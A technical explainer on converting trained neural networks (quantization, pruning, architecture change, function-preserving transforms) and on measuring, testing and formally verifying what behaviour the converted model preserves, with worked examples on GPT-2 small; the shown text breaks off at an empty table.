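# Converting trained neural networks while preserving chosen behaviour, and its use in interpretability

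## What it means to convert a trained model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets using examples. Converting a trained network means using it to produce another model, which may be a smaller or larger network, one that stores its numbers less precisely, one with a different architecture, or a program that a person can read. The original network is called the source model and the result is called the target model. The target has to keep something of the source, but how much it keeps varies widely. Some targets give the same output as the source on every possible input, while others only come close to the source's score on a single test.

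Engineers convert models mostly to run them on cheaper hardware. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, are interested in conversion because a simpler target might help explain a complicated source. Both uses depend on what a network consists of and what passes between its parts.

### Inside a transformer

Most interpretability research studies the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A convenient example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, with 117 million parameters according to *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), but its structure resembles that of much larger models. Cho, Kim and colleagues chose it for the teaching tool in *Transformer Explainer* (2024) partly because of this resemblance and partly because it runs quickly.

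A language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text. For example, the obvious next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this form to study GPT-2 small, and named the task indirect object identification.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or single characters. The example sentence has fourteen, one for each word and one for the comma. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector, and adds a second vector for the token's position in the sentence. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024).

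The fourteen vectors pass through 12 layers, also known as blocks. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both work by addition. If h stands for the vectors on entering a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

leaving aside a rescaling step, and passes h″ to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Every part of the network reads from it and adds to it, and whatever one part adds stays there unless a later part cancels it.

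Attention moves information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer, working in parallel. For every token, a head computes three vectors of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. To update the last token, "to", the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to that point, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, expands the result to 768 numbers and adds it to the residual stream at "to". If nearly all the weight falls on "Mary", information about Mary reaches the position where the model makes its prediction.

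The MLP treats each token's vector h separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the W's and b's are parameters and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on one number at a time. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is the activation of one neuron. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across tokens, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

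The network's activations are all the numbers it computes while processing an input. They vary with the input, unlike the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "to" into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary and John type, Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the right name an average probability of 49%. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The loss used in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.71 at a probability of 49% and zero at 100%. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over a large body of text.

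### Tools for studying activations

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the activations. For example, a researcher could train a probe on the activations at the second "John" to tell whether the name has occurred before. A good score means that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may ignore it.

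A steering vector is a direction v in activation space that can be used to change a model's behaviour directly. The researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. A common way to find v is to average the activations over prompts that produce a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract the average over prompts that do not.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, matches one recognisable concept, which single neurons often fail to do. The rebuilt vector differs somewhat from the original. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million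 features. When the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a task. For the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some turn attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

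Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what depends on it. The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero, but other parts may rely on its usual level of activity, so Wang and colleagues set the output to an average value instead. Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. When they ablated the heads that copy the name, backup heads that normally do little copied it instead.

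Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. A researcher runs the model on the original sentence and saves its activations. They then run it on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John", and replace one activation with its saved value from the original sentence. If the prediction moves towards "Mary", that activation carries information about the difference between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that this tests only whether the activation is enough to restore the answer. To test whether the answer depends on it, the researcher has to patch in the other direction, from the altered sentence into the original.

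### Kinds of conversion

The mildest conversions change only the file format or the programming framework. Developers often need to run a network outside the framework they built it in, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and ONNX is a common exchange format for this. The mathematics should stay the same, but the conversion software has faults. Jajal, Kocinare and Lu (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, analysed 200 issues that users had reported with ONNX converters and found that 33% of the failures involved semantically incorrect models, meaning that the converted model did not compute the same thing as the original. Because the sample contains only reported problems, it cannot be used to estimate how often conversion goes wrong overall, but it does show that a conversion can finish without an error message and still change the function. *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations*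 (2025) accordingly tests five networks, with between 6 and 25 layers, first for whether the migration works and then for whether it preserves their functional behaviour.

A second kind of conversion changes numerical precision by rounding the parameters to fewer bits, which is known as quantization. GPT-2 small takes up about 470 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter and about a quarter of that at 8 bits. Quantization keeps the network's layout but changes nearly every number in it, so the outputs shift a little.

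Conversions can also change a network's width (the number of values in each layer) or depth (the number of layers). Pruning removes weights or whole components. In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) reduced GPT-2 Large to the size of GPT-2 Small by training one new block to replace every three old ones. A network can also be grown, sometimes without changing its behaviour. Each transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, so a new layer that adds zero has no effect on the output until further training changes what it adds. A change of weights or architecture that keeps the output the same for every input is called a function-preserving transformation.

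Changing the architecture goes further, because the target then computes with different operations. Subramaniam and colleagues replaced the attention in GPT-2 with recurrent layers, which process tokens one after another and carry a memory forward. They also turned a convolutional image classifier, which slides small filters across a picture, into a network of fully connected layers. The parameters of a convolution or an attention head have no obvious counterparts in the new design, so the target has to learn its weights instead of copying them.

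Finally, a conversion may change the form of description, from a network to a program or some other explicit set of rules. Barez and colleagues trace this idea to work in the 1990s that extracted finite state automata (simple machines that step between a fixed number of states) from recurrent networks. The compiler in *Tracr* (2023) works in the opposite direction, turning programs in a small language named RASP into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the network's algorithm in advance. *Neural Network Conversion of Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) trains a neural network to replace another type of classifier.

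That last method is a form of distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, usually with no constraint on how the student computes them.

### Building a model, or mapping between two

All the conversions above start from one trained network and produce a new target that an engineer can run and test on its own. A different operation starts from two existing networks and learns a map from the activations of one to those of the other. It changes neither network and produces only the map.

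The simplest such map is a stitch. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream and GPT-2 Large has 1,280, so a stitch from the small model to the large one could be s(h) = Wh + b, where W is a 1,280 × 768 matrix. To fit W and b, one runs both models on the same texts. To test the stitch, one can run the small model's early layers on the Mary and John sentence, translate the activations, run the large model's later layers on the result, and check whether the output is still "Mary". Barez and colleagues describe crosscoders, a more elaborate version related to sparse autoencoders. A crosscoder encodes the activations of two models, which can differ in size, into a shared set of features.

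Converting a network and comparing two networks are easy to confuse because both can use the same measures. Subramaniam and colleagues train each replacement part to score well on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Researchers also use CKA to compare independently trained networks, where a high score shows that the networks arrange inputs similarly without having been trained to match. When CKA is the training objective, a high score mainly shows that the optimisation succeeded.

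A newly built target may perform badly because its training was too short or the new architecture is unsuitable, whereas a stitch may perform badly because the two models represent the sentence differently or the map is too simple to connect them. Making the map more flexible is risky, because a flexible enough map can produce the match by itself. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and others in which a sufficiently complex map could match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen explanation.

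### Why convert a model at all

People most often convert a trained model because it is too large or too slow for the device on which it has to run. Subramaniam and colleagues argue that the best architecture for training need not be the one that people deploy. Conversion also reuses earlier training, so a developer who wants to try several designs can derive each of them from one source model instead of starting afresh. *Neural Network Conversion of Machine Learning Pipelines* adds that when all the components of a system are neural networks, developers can more easily chain them together and optimise the whole system, on hardware designed for the purpose.

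Converting a trained model appeals to interpretability researchers because it could let them study a simpler object in place of a complex one. Sharkey and colleagues note that fine-tuning an existing model to make it easier to interpret could be less expensive than training an interpretable one from scratch. Another approach is to build a replacement model, which substitutes more readable components for the original MLPs, and look for circuits in it. But the replacement only approximates the original, and Barez and colleagues caution that a circuit found in it may cover only part of the original's mechanism. Proposals to explain a large model through a separate, smaller one face the same problem to a greater degree, because the two models differ more.

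Suppose someone converts GPT-2 small and the target still completes the sentence with "Mary". Even the source model's score on this task depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues found that it ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts may differ, and the scoring probably does too, since it is easier to rank the right name above one other name than above every other token in the vocabulary. A target could match one of these figures and miss the other, or match both and still do badly on ordinary text. It could even give the same output as the source on every input and still differ internally. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the entire residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.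 A probe or steering vector from before the rotation would no longer work. For any conversion, one therefore has to ask which property the target keeps, on which inputs, and what the evidence is.

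## Choosing what must be preserved, and measuring it

A preserved property is a feature of the source model that the target must share. Defining one precisely requires a measure, a set of inputs and a tolerance (the largest difference that still counts as preservation). The table lists the most common candidates, where f is the source model and g is the target.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Same output on every input | f(x) = g(x) for every possible x |
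| Close output distributions | Average KL divergence between f and g on a stated set of inputs is below a limit |
| Same answers item by item | Share of items with a different answer is below a limit |
| Same benchmark score | The two accuracies differ by less than a limit |
| Same rate of a named behaviour | For example, refusal rates on stated prompts differ by less than a limit |
| Same linearly readable information | A linear probe works as well on g's activations as on f's |
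| Same causal mechanism | Swapping corresponding internal values has the same effect in f and g |

The output properties become looser going down the table. Linearly readable information and causal mechanism belong on a separate scale, because they concern activations.

There are two basic ways to loosen a property, which *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* describes for explanations of networks. One is to restrict the inputs, for example by requiring exact agreement only on the Mary and John sentences. The other is to keep all the inputs but compare only some feature of the output, such as whether a reply is a refusal. Most practical properties combine the two. A refusal rate on 3,000 prompts leaves out all other prompts and everything about the replies except whether they are refusals.

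### Comparing outputs

Exact equality is hard to use because two computers can round the same calculation differently. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses two weaker definitions. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X. They are Top-1 equivalent if the same class has the highest score in both networks for every x in X. Neither implies the other. Outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 in each entry but have different top classes, while (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) differ by 0.48 in each entry but have the same top class.

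For language models, the usual measure of how far one distribution over the next token, P, is from another, Q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose that for some prompt the source gives three tokens probabilities P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the target gives Q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The divergence KL(P‖Q) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.112 − 0.086 + 0, or about 0.025 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is the average extra loss from predicting with Q when the text comes from P. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Swapping them gives a slightly different value, with KL(Q‖P) about 0.026.

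Here, a divergence of only 0.025 is enough to turn a clear lead for the source's most likely token into a tie. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, no probability can change by more than √(KL/2), which is 0.11 in this case. This bound guarantees that the top token stays the most likely only if its lead is more than twice that, about 0.22, and the source's lead was 0.2.

An average can hide large divergences on a few prompts. A mean of 0.025 over 1,000 prompts could come from 0.025 on each prompt, or from 25 on a single prompt and zero on the rest, so the largest values are worth reporting too. Divergence also accumulates over a reply. At an average of 0.025 nats per token, it reaches 2.5 nats over 100 tokens, and the two models may well write different things.

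Comparing answers question by question is simpler. Suppose the source and the target each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both get the same 640 right and the same 240 wrong, and each gets 60 right that the other gets wrong. Their scores are equal, but 120 questions, or 12%, have flipped between right and wrong. When both scores are 70%, anywhere from zero to 60% of questions could have flipped. The flip count also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which can occur on the 240 questions that both get wrong.

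The rate of a named behaviour has the same weakness as a score, because two models can refuse equally often but refuse different prompts. Measuring rare behaviours also requires large samples. Suppose the target produces no failures in 3,000 independent prompts. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The failure rate is therefore at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of prompts approximates this bound, so a bound of one in a million would take about three million prompts.

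This bound holds only for the distribution that the prompts came from, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for prompts that fail. The prompts must also be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent prompts. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

### Comparing what happens inside

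A researcher can check whether linearly readable information has survived by training a new probe on the target's activations or by reusing the probe from the source. Reusing the probe also tests whether the information can still be read along the same direction. After a rotation of the residual stream, or any other invertible linear change h′ = Ah, the old probe w will usually fail, but a new one can find the direction (A⁻¹)ᵀw, which gives the same reading on the target as w gave on the source. The old probe is the one to test if the conversion is meant to keep an existing monitor running.

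Neither test shows that the network uses the information. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, similarly criticises measures that only correlate two networks' activations, such as CKA, because noise or differences that have no effect on behaviour can change their scores. Comparing mechanisms requires changing something inside the network and observing what happens.

Causal abstraction is the most precise version of this idea. It matches a network with a simple causal model, in which a few variables determine one another, so that changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, test this match. For example, a causal model for adding three numbers, a, b and c, could first compute S = a + b and then output S + c.

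1. Run the causal model on a base input, (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a donor input, (4, 5, 7), which papers usually call the source input. S is 9 and the output is 16.
3. Run the base input again, but set S to 9. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same in the network, by patching the activation that supposedly holds S from the donor run into the base run. If the output is 12, the network matches the causal model on this pair.

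The value 12 is informative because it differs from both original answers. The network would give 6 if the swap had no effect and 16 if it carried over everything. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if the match holds for every pair of inputs and every variable. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs they did not use to find the activations and report the share that match, which is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

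Consider two networks that each compute a + b + c by summing two hidden neurons. The neurons hold a + b and c in network A, and a and b + c in network B. Swapping the first neuron in A gives 9 + 3 = 12, as the causal model predicts. No swap in B gives 12, since swapping the first neuron gives 4 + 5 = 9, swapping the second gives 1 + 12 = 13, and swapping both gives 16. The causal model is therefore an abstraction of A but not of B, although the two networks compute the same function. A linear probe can also read a + b from A's hidden neurons but not from B's, so networks with equal outputs can differ in what a probe can read from them.

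A variable need not sit in a single neuron. Suppose network C's neurons hold (a + b + c)/√2 and (a + b − c)/√2, and its output is √2 times the first. Swapping the first neuron gives 16 and swapping the second gives 6, so neither looks like S. But adding the two neurons and dividing by √2 gives a + b, while subtracting them and dividing by √2 gives c. Swapping only the a + b part and converting back gives 12. Distributed Alignment Search, a method that Grant describes, learns such a change of coordinates from data. With Q for the learned rotation and D for a matrix that selects the coordinates to swap, the new activation is

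h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_base + D Q h_donor]

One can show that a source and a target share a mechanism by matching both to the same causal model or by swapping activations directly between them. Swapping, which Grant's method does in both directions, does not require writing down the causal model.

Larger networks can also reach the same score in different ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 variants of a transformer for each algorithm, and all 600 models scored at least 96%. They then compared the models using a measure based on how well one model's activations map linearly onto another's. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.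 The result shows that a model's mechanism can't be inferred from its score. It doesn't show how often trained models with equal scores differ internally, because Sun and Toneva chose the task for allowing several solutions.

### Which properties imply which

If two networks give the same output on every input, they also match on all the other output properties, whatever the prompts. This implies nothing about their internal mechanisms, as networks A and B show. Even when the mechanisms look much the same, the same experiment can give different results. For example, if one neuron is replaced by two identical copies, each with half its outgoing weight, ablating one copy removes only half the original neuron's effect.

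Distributions must be very close to guarantee similar rates of behaviour. By Pinsker's inequality, the rate of any behaviour that depends only on the reply can differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the average divergence of whole replies. Using this bound to guarantee a refusal rate within one percentage point would require a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats per reply, so it is usually easier to count refusals directly. Even when distributions are close, individual answers can differ, because a small change can reverse the order of two nearly tied answers.

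If the target gets the same benchmark items right as the original network, it has the same score, and if at most 1% of items change between right and wrong, the scores differ by at most one percentage point. But two networks can have the same or similar scores while getting many different items right. A benchmark score also gives no information about refusals unless the benchmark contains prompts that the model might refuse.

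A network's internal properties imply little about its outputs. Replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers would leave the earlier activations unchanged, and probes on them would work as well as before, but the output would be useless. A perfect causal match does imply the right answers on the task the causal model describes, but it doesn't determine how confident the network is in those answers or what it does with other inputs.

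### Proving that two networks are equivalent

A proof can establish that a property holds for every input, which no amount of testing can do. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the general verification problem, which is to find an input that meets a given condition and makes the network produce an output specified as unsafe, or to prove that no such input exists. For equivalence between two networks, the unsafe output is a difference greater than ε between their outputs.

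If the neurons use a function made of straight pieces, such as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), it is possible in principle to check equivalence exactly. However, each neuron can be on or off, so the number of cases can double with every neuron. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence, so no algorithm is fast in every case unless P = NP.

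Verification tools therefore usually compute bounds instead of exact values. Bounding the two networks separately works badly. Suppose the source computes 2x, the target computes 1.9x after rounding, and x lies between 0 and 1. The outputs lie between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 1.9, which on its own would allow a difference of 2. The real difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1. Differential verification avoids this problem by tracking the difference itself through the layers. If x is the source's activation on entering a layer and d is the difference between the two networks so far, the difference before the layer's nonlinear step is

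d_new = (W − W′)x + W′d + (b − b′)

where W and b are the source's weights and biases, and W′ and b′ are the target's. When the weights are nearly the same, the bound stays small. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example with two copies of one small network, in which the tracked difference comes out as exactly zero.

Teuber and colleagues tested this approach on pruned networks. On image classifiers for handwritten digits, their tool proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the best general-purpose verifier. The tool did not help with Top-1 equivalence, which they note is typically impossible to prove over large regions because pruning changes some answers. They propose requiring the same answer only where the source's confidence exceeds a threshold. For networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider,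 their tool proved this property in 77 cases, compared with 18 for the general-purpose verifier. The strength of the guarantee depends on the threshold, which had to be 0.9999999 for some networks. Teuber and colleagues call this an extremely limited guarantee.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) loosens the property differently, by requiring the two networks' outputs to be within ε of each other on at least a share γ of the inputs. This distinguishes a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%, though both would fail the strict test. But γ measures volume, and most of the space of possible images is noise, so two networks could agree on a high share of the whole space and still differ on many photographs. *SimCert* also certifies regions around a chosen input, which partly addresses this problem.

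Their certificates can be very conservative, so a low certified probability doesn't necessarily mean that the networks differ much. In an example with a single input, they calculate that the outputs are within 0.5 of each other with probability at least 0.236, up from 0.139 with an older method. Calculating the probability directly from the same bounds on the difference gives at least 0.78, though direct calculation becomes harder with many inputs.

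The networks in these studies are all far smaller than GPT-2 small. Li and colleagues use classifiers for small images and ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ACAS Xu and similar image datasets for the related problem of comparing two runs of one network.

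Proofs are feasible for much larger models when both versions have the same weights and differ only in the order or layout of the calculation. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks whether a model split across several devices performs the same calculation as the single-device version. The tool applies rules of algebra to both versions, grouping expressions that must be equal, until the two outputs fall into the same group or no rule applies. It reuses its work on repeated layers and can verify Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, within minutes on an ordinary machine. It also found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's software.

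*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, two popular programs that run language models. The programs store some of GPT-2's weight matrices in different orientations and divide up the attention calculation differently. The paper's tool proposes rules for connecting the two versions and proves some of them, but it can only test others on random values because it has no access to the internals of some optimised operations. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones. Methods like these suit the changes of format and framework described earlier, but they cannot certify quantization or pruning, which change the numbers themselves.

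### Testing whether two models' outputs differ

For language models whose weights have changed, the practical option is to sample outputs and compare them statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises. They collect replies to the same prompts from a reference model and from the company's service, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

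MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the reference, z and z′ are two from the service, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the models are the same, replies match across the two sets as often as within each set, so the expected result is zero. To judge whether a value above zero could be due to chance, one can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and recompute the value each time.

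With 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt on average, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They point out that the usual audits, which always take the most probable token and check accuracy on short questions, can miss such differences. For example, token probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) give the same token under that procedure, but each token appears at a different rate when a user samples replies.

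Other tests need more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that ranks a reply from the service among replies from a local copy of the reference model, typically 100 of them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses the log probabilities some services return. The test sends the letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log probability of each candidate token. On 290 altered versions of five models, it had an AUC of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test and 0.878 for a test based on benchmark accuracy. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

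Choosing the right prompts can increase sensitivity further. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) shows that when sampling strongly favours the top token, the most sensitive prompts are those where two or more tokens tie for first place. A tiny change in the weights can then determine which token appears. These prompts are good for detecting a change, but they exaggerate how much it matters in ordinary use.

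Chauvin and colleagues also found that the log probabilities from one service fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the server processes different users' requests together. One should therefore measure how much the source's outputs vary on identical inputs before comparing a target with it, because a tolerance smaller than that variation would reject an unchanged model.

With enough samples, these tests will detect almost any change, including changes nobody cares about. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that covers one behaviour at a time and tolerates small shifts. A scoring function rates each reply, for example for toxicity, and the test checks whether the two models' score distributions differ by more than a tolerance, ε. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new batch of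 scores, using a small network trained on earlier batches to tell the models apart. If the behaviour has not shifted by more than ε, the probability of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is at most 5%, so the tester can stop and raise an alarm as soon as wealth reaches 20. With ε set to zero, the test detected even the least altered versions of a Llama model almost 80% of the time.

Failing to detect a change is weaker evidence of preservation than it seems, because all of these tests assume that nothing has changed, and a small sample will usually be too weak to reject that assumption. For a conversion, the developer should instead show that the largest difference compatible with the data is within the tolerance. In the example with 60 flips each way, the measured difference in score is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 percentage points in either direction. Showing that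 the score is preserved to within one point would take about 4,600 questions with the same proportion of flips each way.

### A template for stating the property

A complete statement of what must be preserved gives the measure, the inputs, the tolerance and the permitted changes. The table gives example statements for two conversions of GPT-2 small.

| | 8-bit copy for a product | Smaller model for studying name completion |
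|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of sentences on which the preferred name changes; KL divergence on ordinary text | Interchange intervention accuracy for the variable "which name occurs twice" |
| Inputs | 5,000 new Mary and John sentences; 5,000 passages from the product's own traffic | 5,000 pairs of Mary and John sentences, with names that did not appear when fitting the map |
| Tolerance | At most 1% of preferred names change, and mean KL is at most 0.01 nats per token, both at the upper 95% confidence limit | Both models score at least 90%, and the 95% interval for the difference lies within 3 points |
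| Permitted changes | Any change to weights and activations | Number of layers and heads, and the coordinates of the residual stream; the order of the steps must stay the same |

The permitted changes determine what else has to be tested again. The specification for the 8-bit copy allows its activations to change, so a probe or steering vector from the original model must be tested on the copy before anyone relies on it. The specification for the smaller model covers only one variable in one type of sentence, so its behaviour on all other text may differ from the original's.

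## Exact conversions: the same function in different weights

A function-preserving transformation turns a source model f with parameters θ_s into a target model g with parameters θ_t so that

f(x; θ_s) = g(x; θ_t) for every input x.

*Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) uses this definition for methods that enlarge a network, but the definition also covers conversions that shrink a network or leave its size unchanged. It does not constrain the activations, so ablations and probes may give different results before and after conversion.

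### Rearranging the weights

The simplest function-preserving transformation changes the order of the neurons in an MLP layer. If the layer computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ and P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, the new weights are

W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, as long as each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. The 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small can be ordered in about 10^9,381 ways, all of which give the same function. A neuron's number therefore identifies it only within one particular set of weights.

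Networks with ReLU neurons allow rescaling too. Because ReLU(λx) = λReLU(x) for any positive λ, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The neuron's activation doubles, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the activation passes a fixed threshold would need a new one. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, which lacks this property.

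In an attention head, queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix A and the key matrix by (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every attention score unchanged. The value and output matrices allow a similar change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a head by the products of these matrices, which don't depend on A. It also shows that one can split a head into two with the same attention pattern, one producing a share α of the original output and the other the remaining 1 − α.

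Whether one can rotate the residual stream depends on the rescaling step that each layer applies before attention and the MLP. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation doesn't change this divisor. For example, rotating (3, 4) can give (5, 0), and both have a root mean square of 3.54. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by its own learned scale, and a rotation would mix entries that have different scales. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also has learned scales and offsets, and it first subtracts the mean of the entries.

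The solution is to move these steps into neighbouring weights, which is called folding. If n is the normalised vector, α the scales and β the offsets, the next linear layer computes

W(α ⊙ n + β) + b = (W diag(α))n + (Wβ + b)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For example, take scales of (2, 3), no offsets, and a row of W equal to (5, 1). For n = (1, −1), the result is 5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 7. After folding, the scales are gone, the row is (10, 3), and the result is 10 − 3 = 7. The mean subtraction is linear, so one can fold it into the matrices that write to the residual stream. What remains is a plain RMSNorm, and any rotation then preserves the function. Theus and colleagues credit this observation to Ashkboos and others.

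Theus and colleagues used these symmetries to compare models from separate training runs. Averaging the weights of two such models usually gives a poor model, partly because corresponding neurons are in different positions. After choosing an order and a rotation that aligned two GPT-2 models, they could move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's with little or no rise in loss. The distance between two sets of weights before alignment can therefore greatly exaggerate how different the models are.

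For ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling don't account for every pair of networks with the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Both sides equal x when x is between 0 and 1, 0 when x is lower and 1 when x is higher. But the left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one, so no change within a single layer can turn one into the other. Zhang and Bölcskei translate networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. For networks that meet a mild technical condition, they prove that two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of this logic can turn one formula into the other in a finite number of steps. The theorem describes all the exact conversions of these networks,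 but it doesn't give a fast way to find them, because the number of steps may be very large.

### Adding neurons and layers

Engineers enlarge trained networks to train a bigger model without starting from random weights. Chen and others introduced Net2Net in 2015, and Painter describes its two operations. One of them widens a layer by copying randomly chosen neurons along with their incoming weights. If a neuron ends up with c copies, counting the original, each copy gets 1/c of the original outgoing weight.

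Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 4h₁ + 2h₂

At x = (3, 1), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 2 and y is 16 + 4 = 20. If we replace h₁ with two copies, each with an outgoing weight of 2, the output is 2 × 4 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 2, which is still 20, and the two networks agree on every other input. But removing h₁ from the original network reduces the output to 4, while removing one copy from the widened network reduces it to 12.

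The copies don't need equal outgoing weights. Any two weights that add up to 4, such as 10 and −6, preserve the function, so removing one copy can leave any value. Painter's own method, R2R, adds pairs of identical neurons whose outgoing weights cancel. For example, two added neurons could both compute ReLU(x₁), with outgoing weights of 5 and −5. Each looks important when removed alone, although together they contribute nothing.

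| Network | Output at (3, 1) | Neuron removed | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
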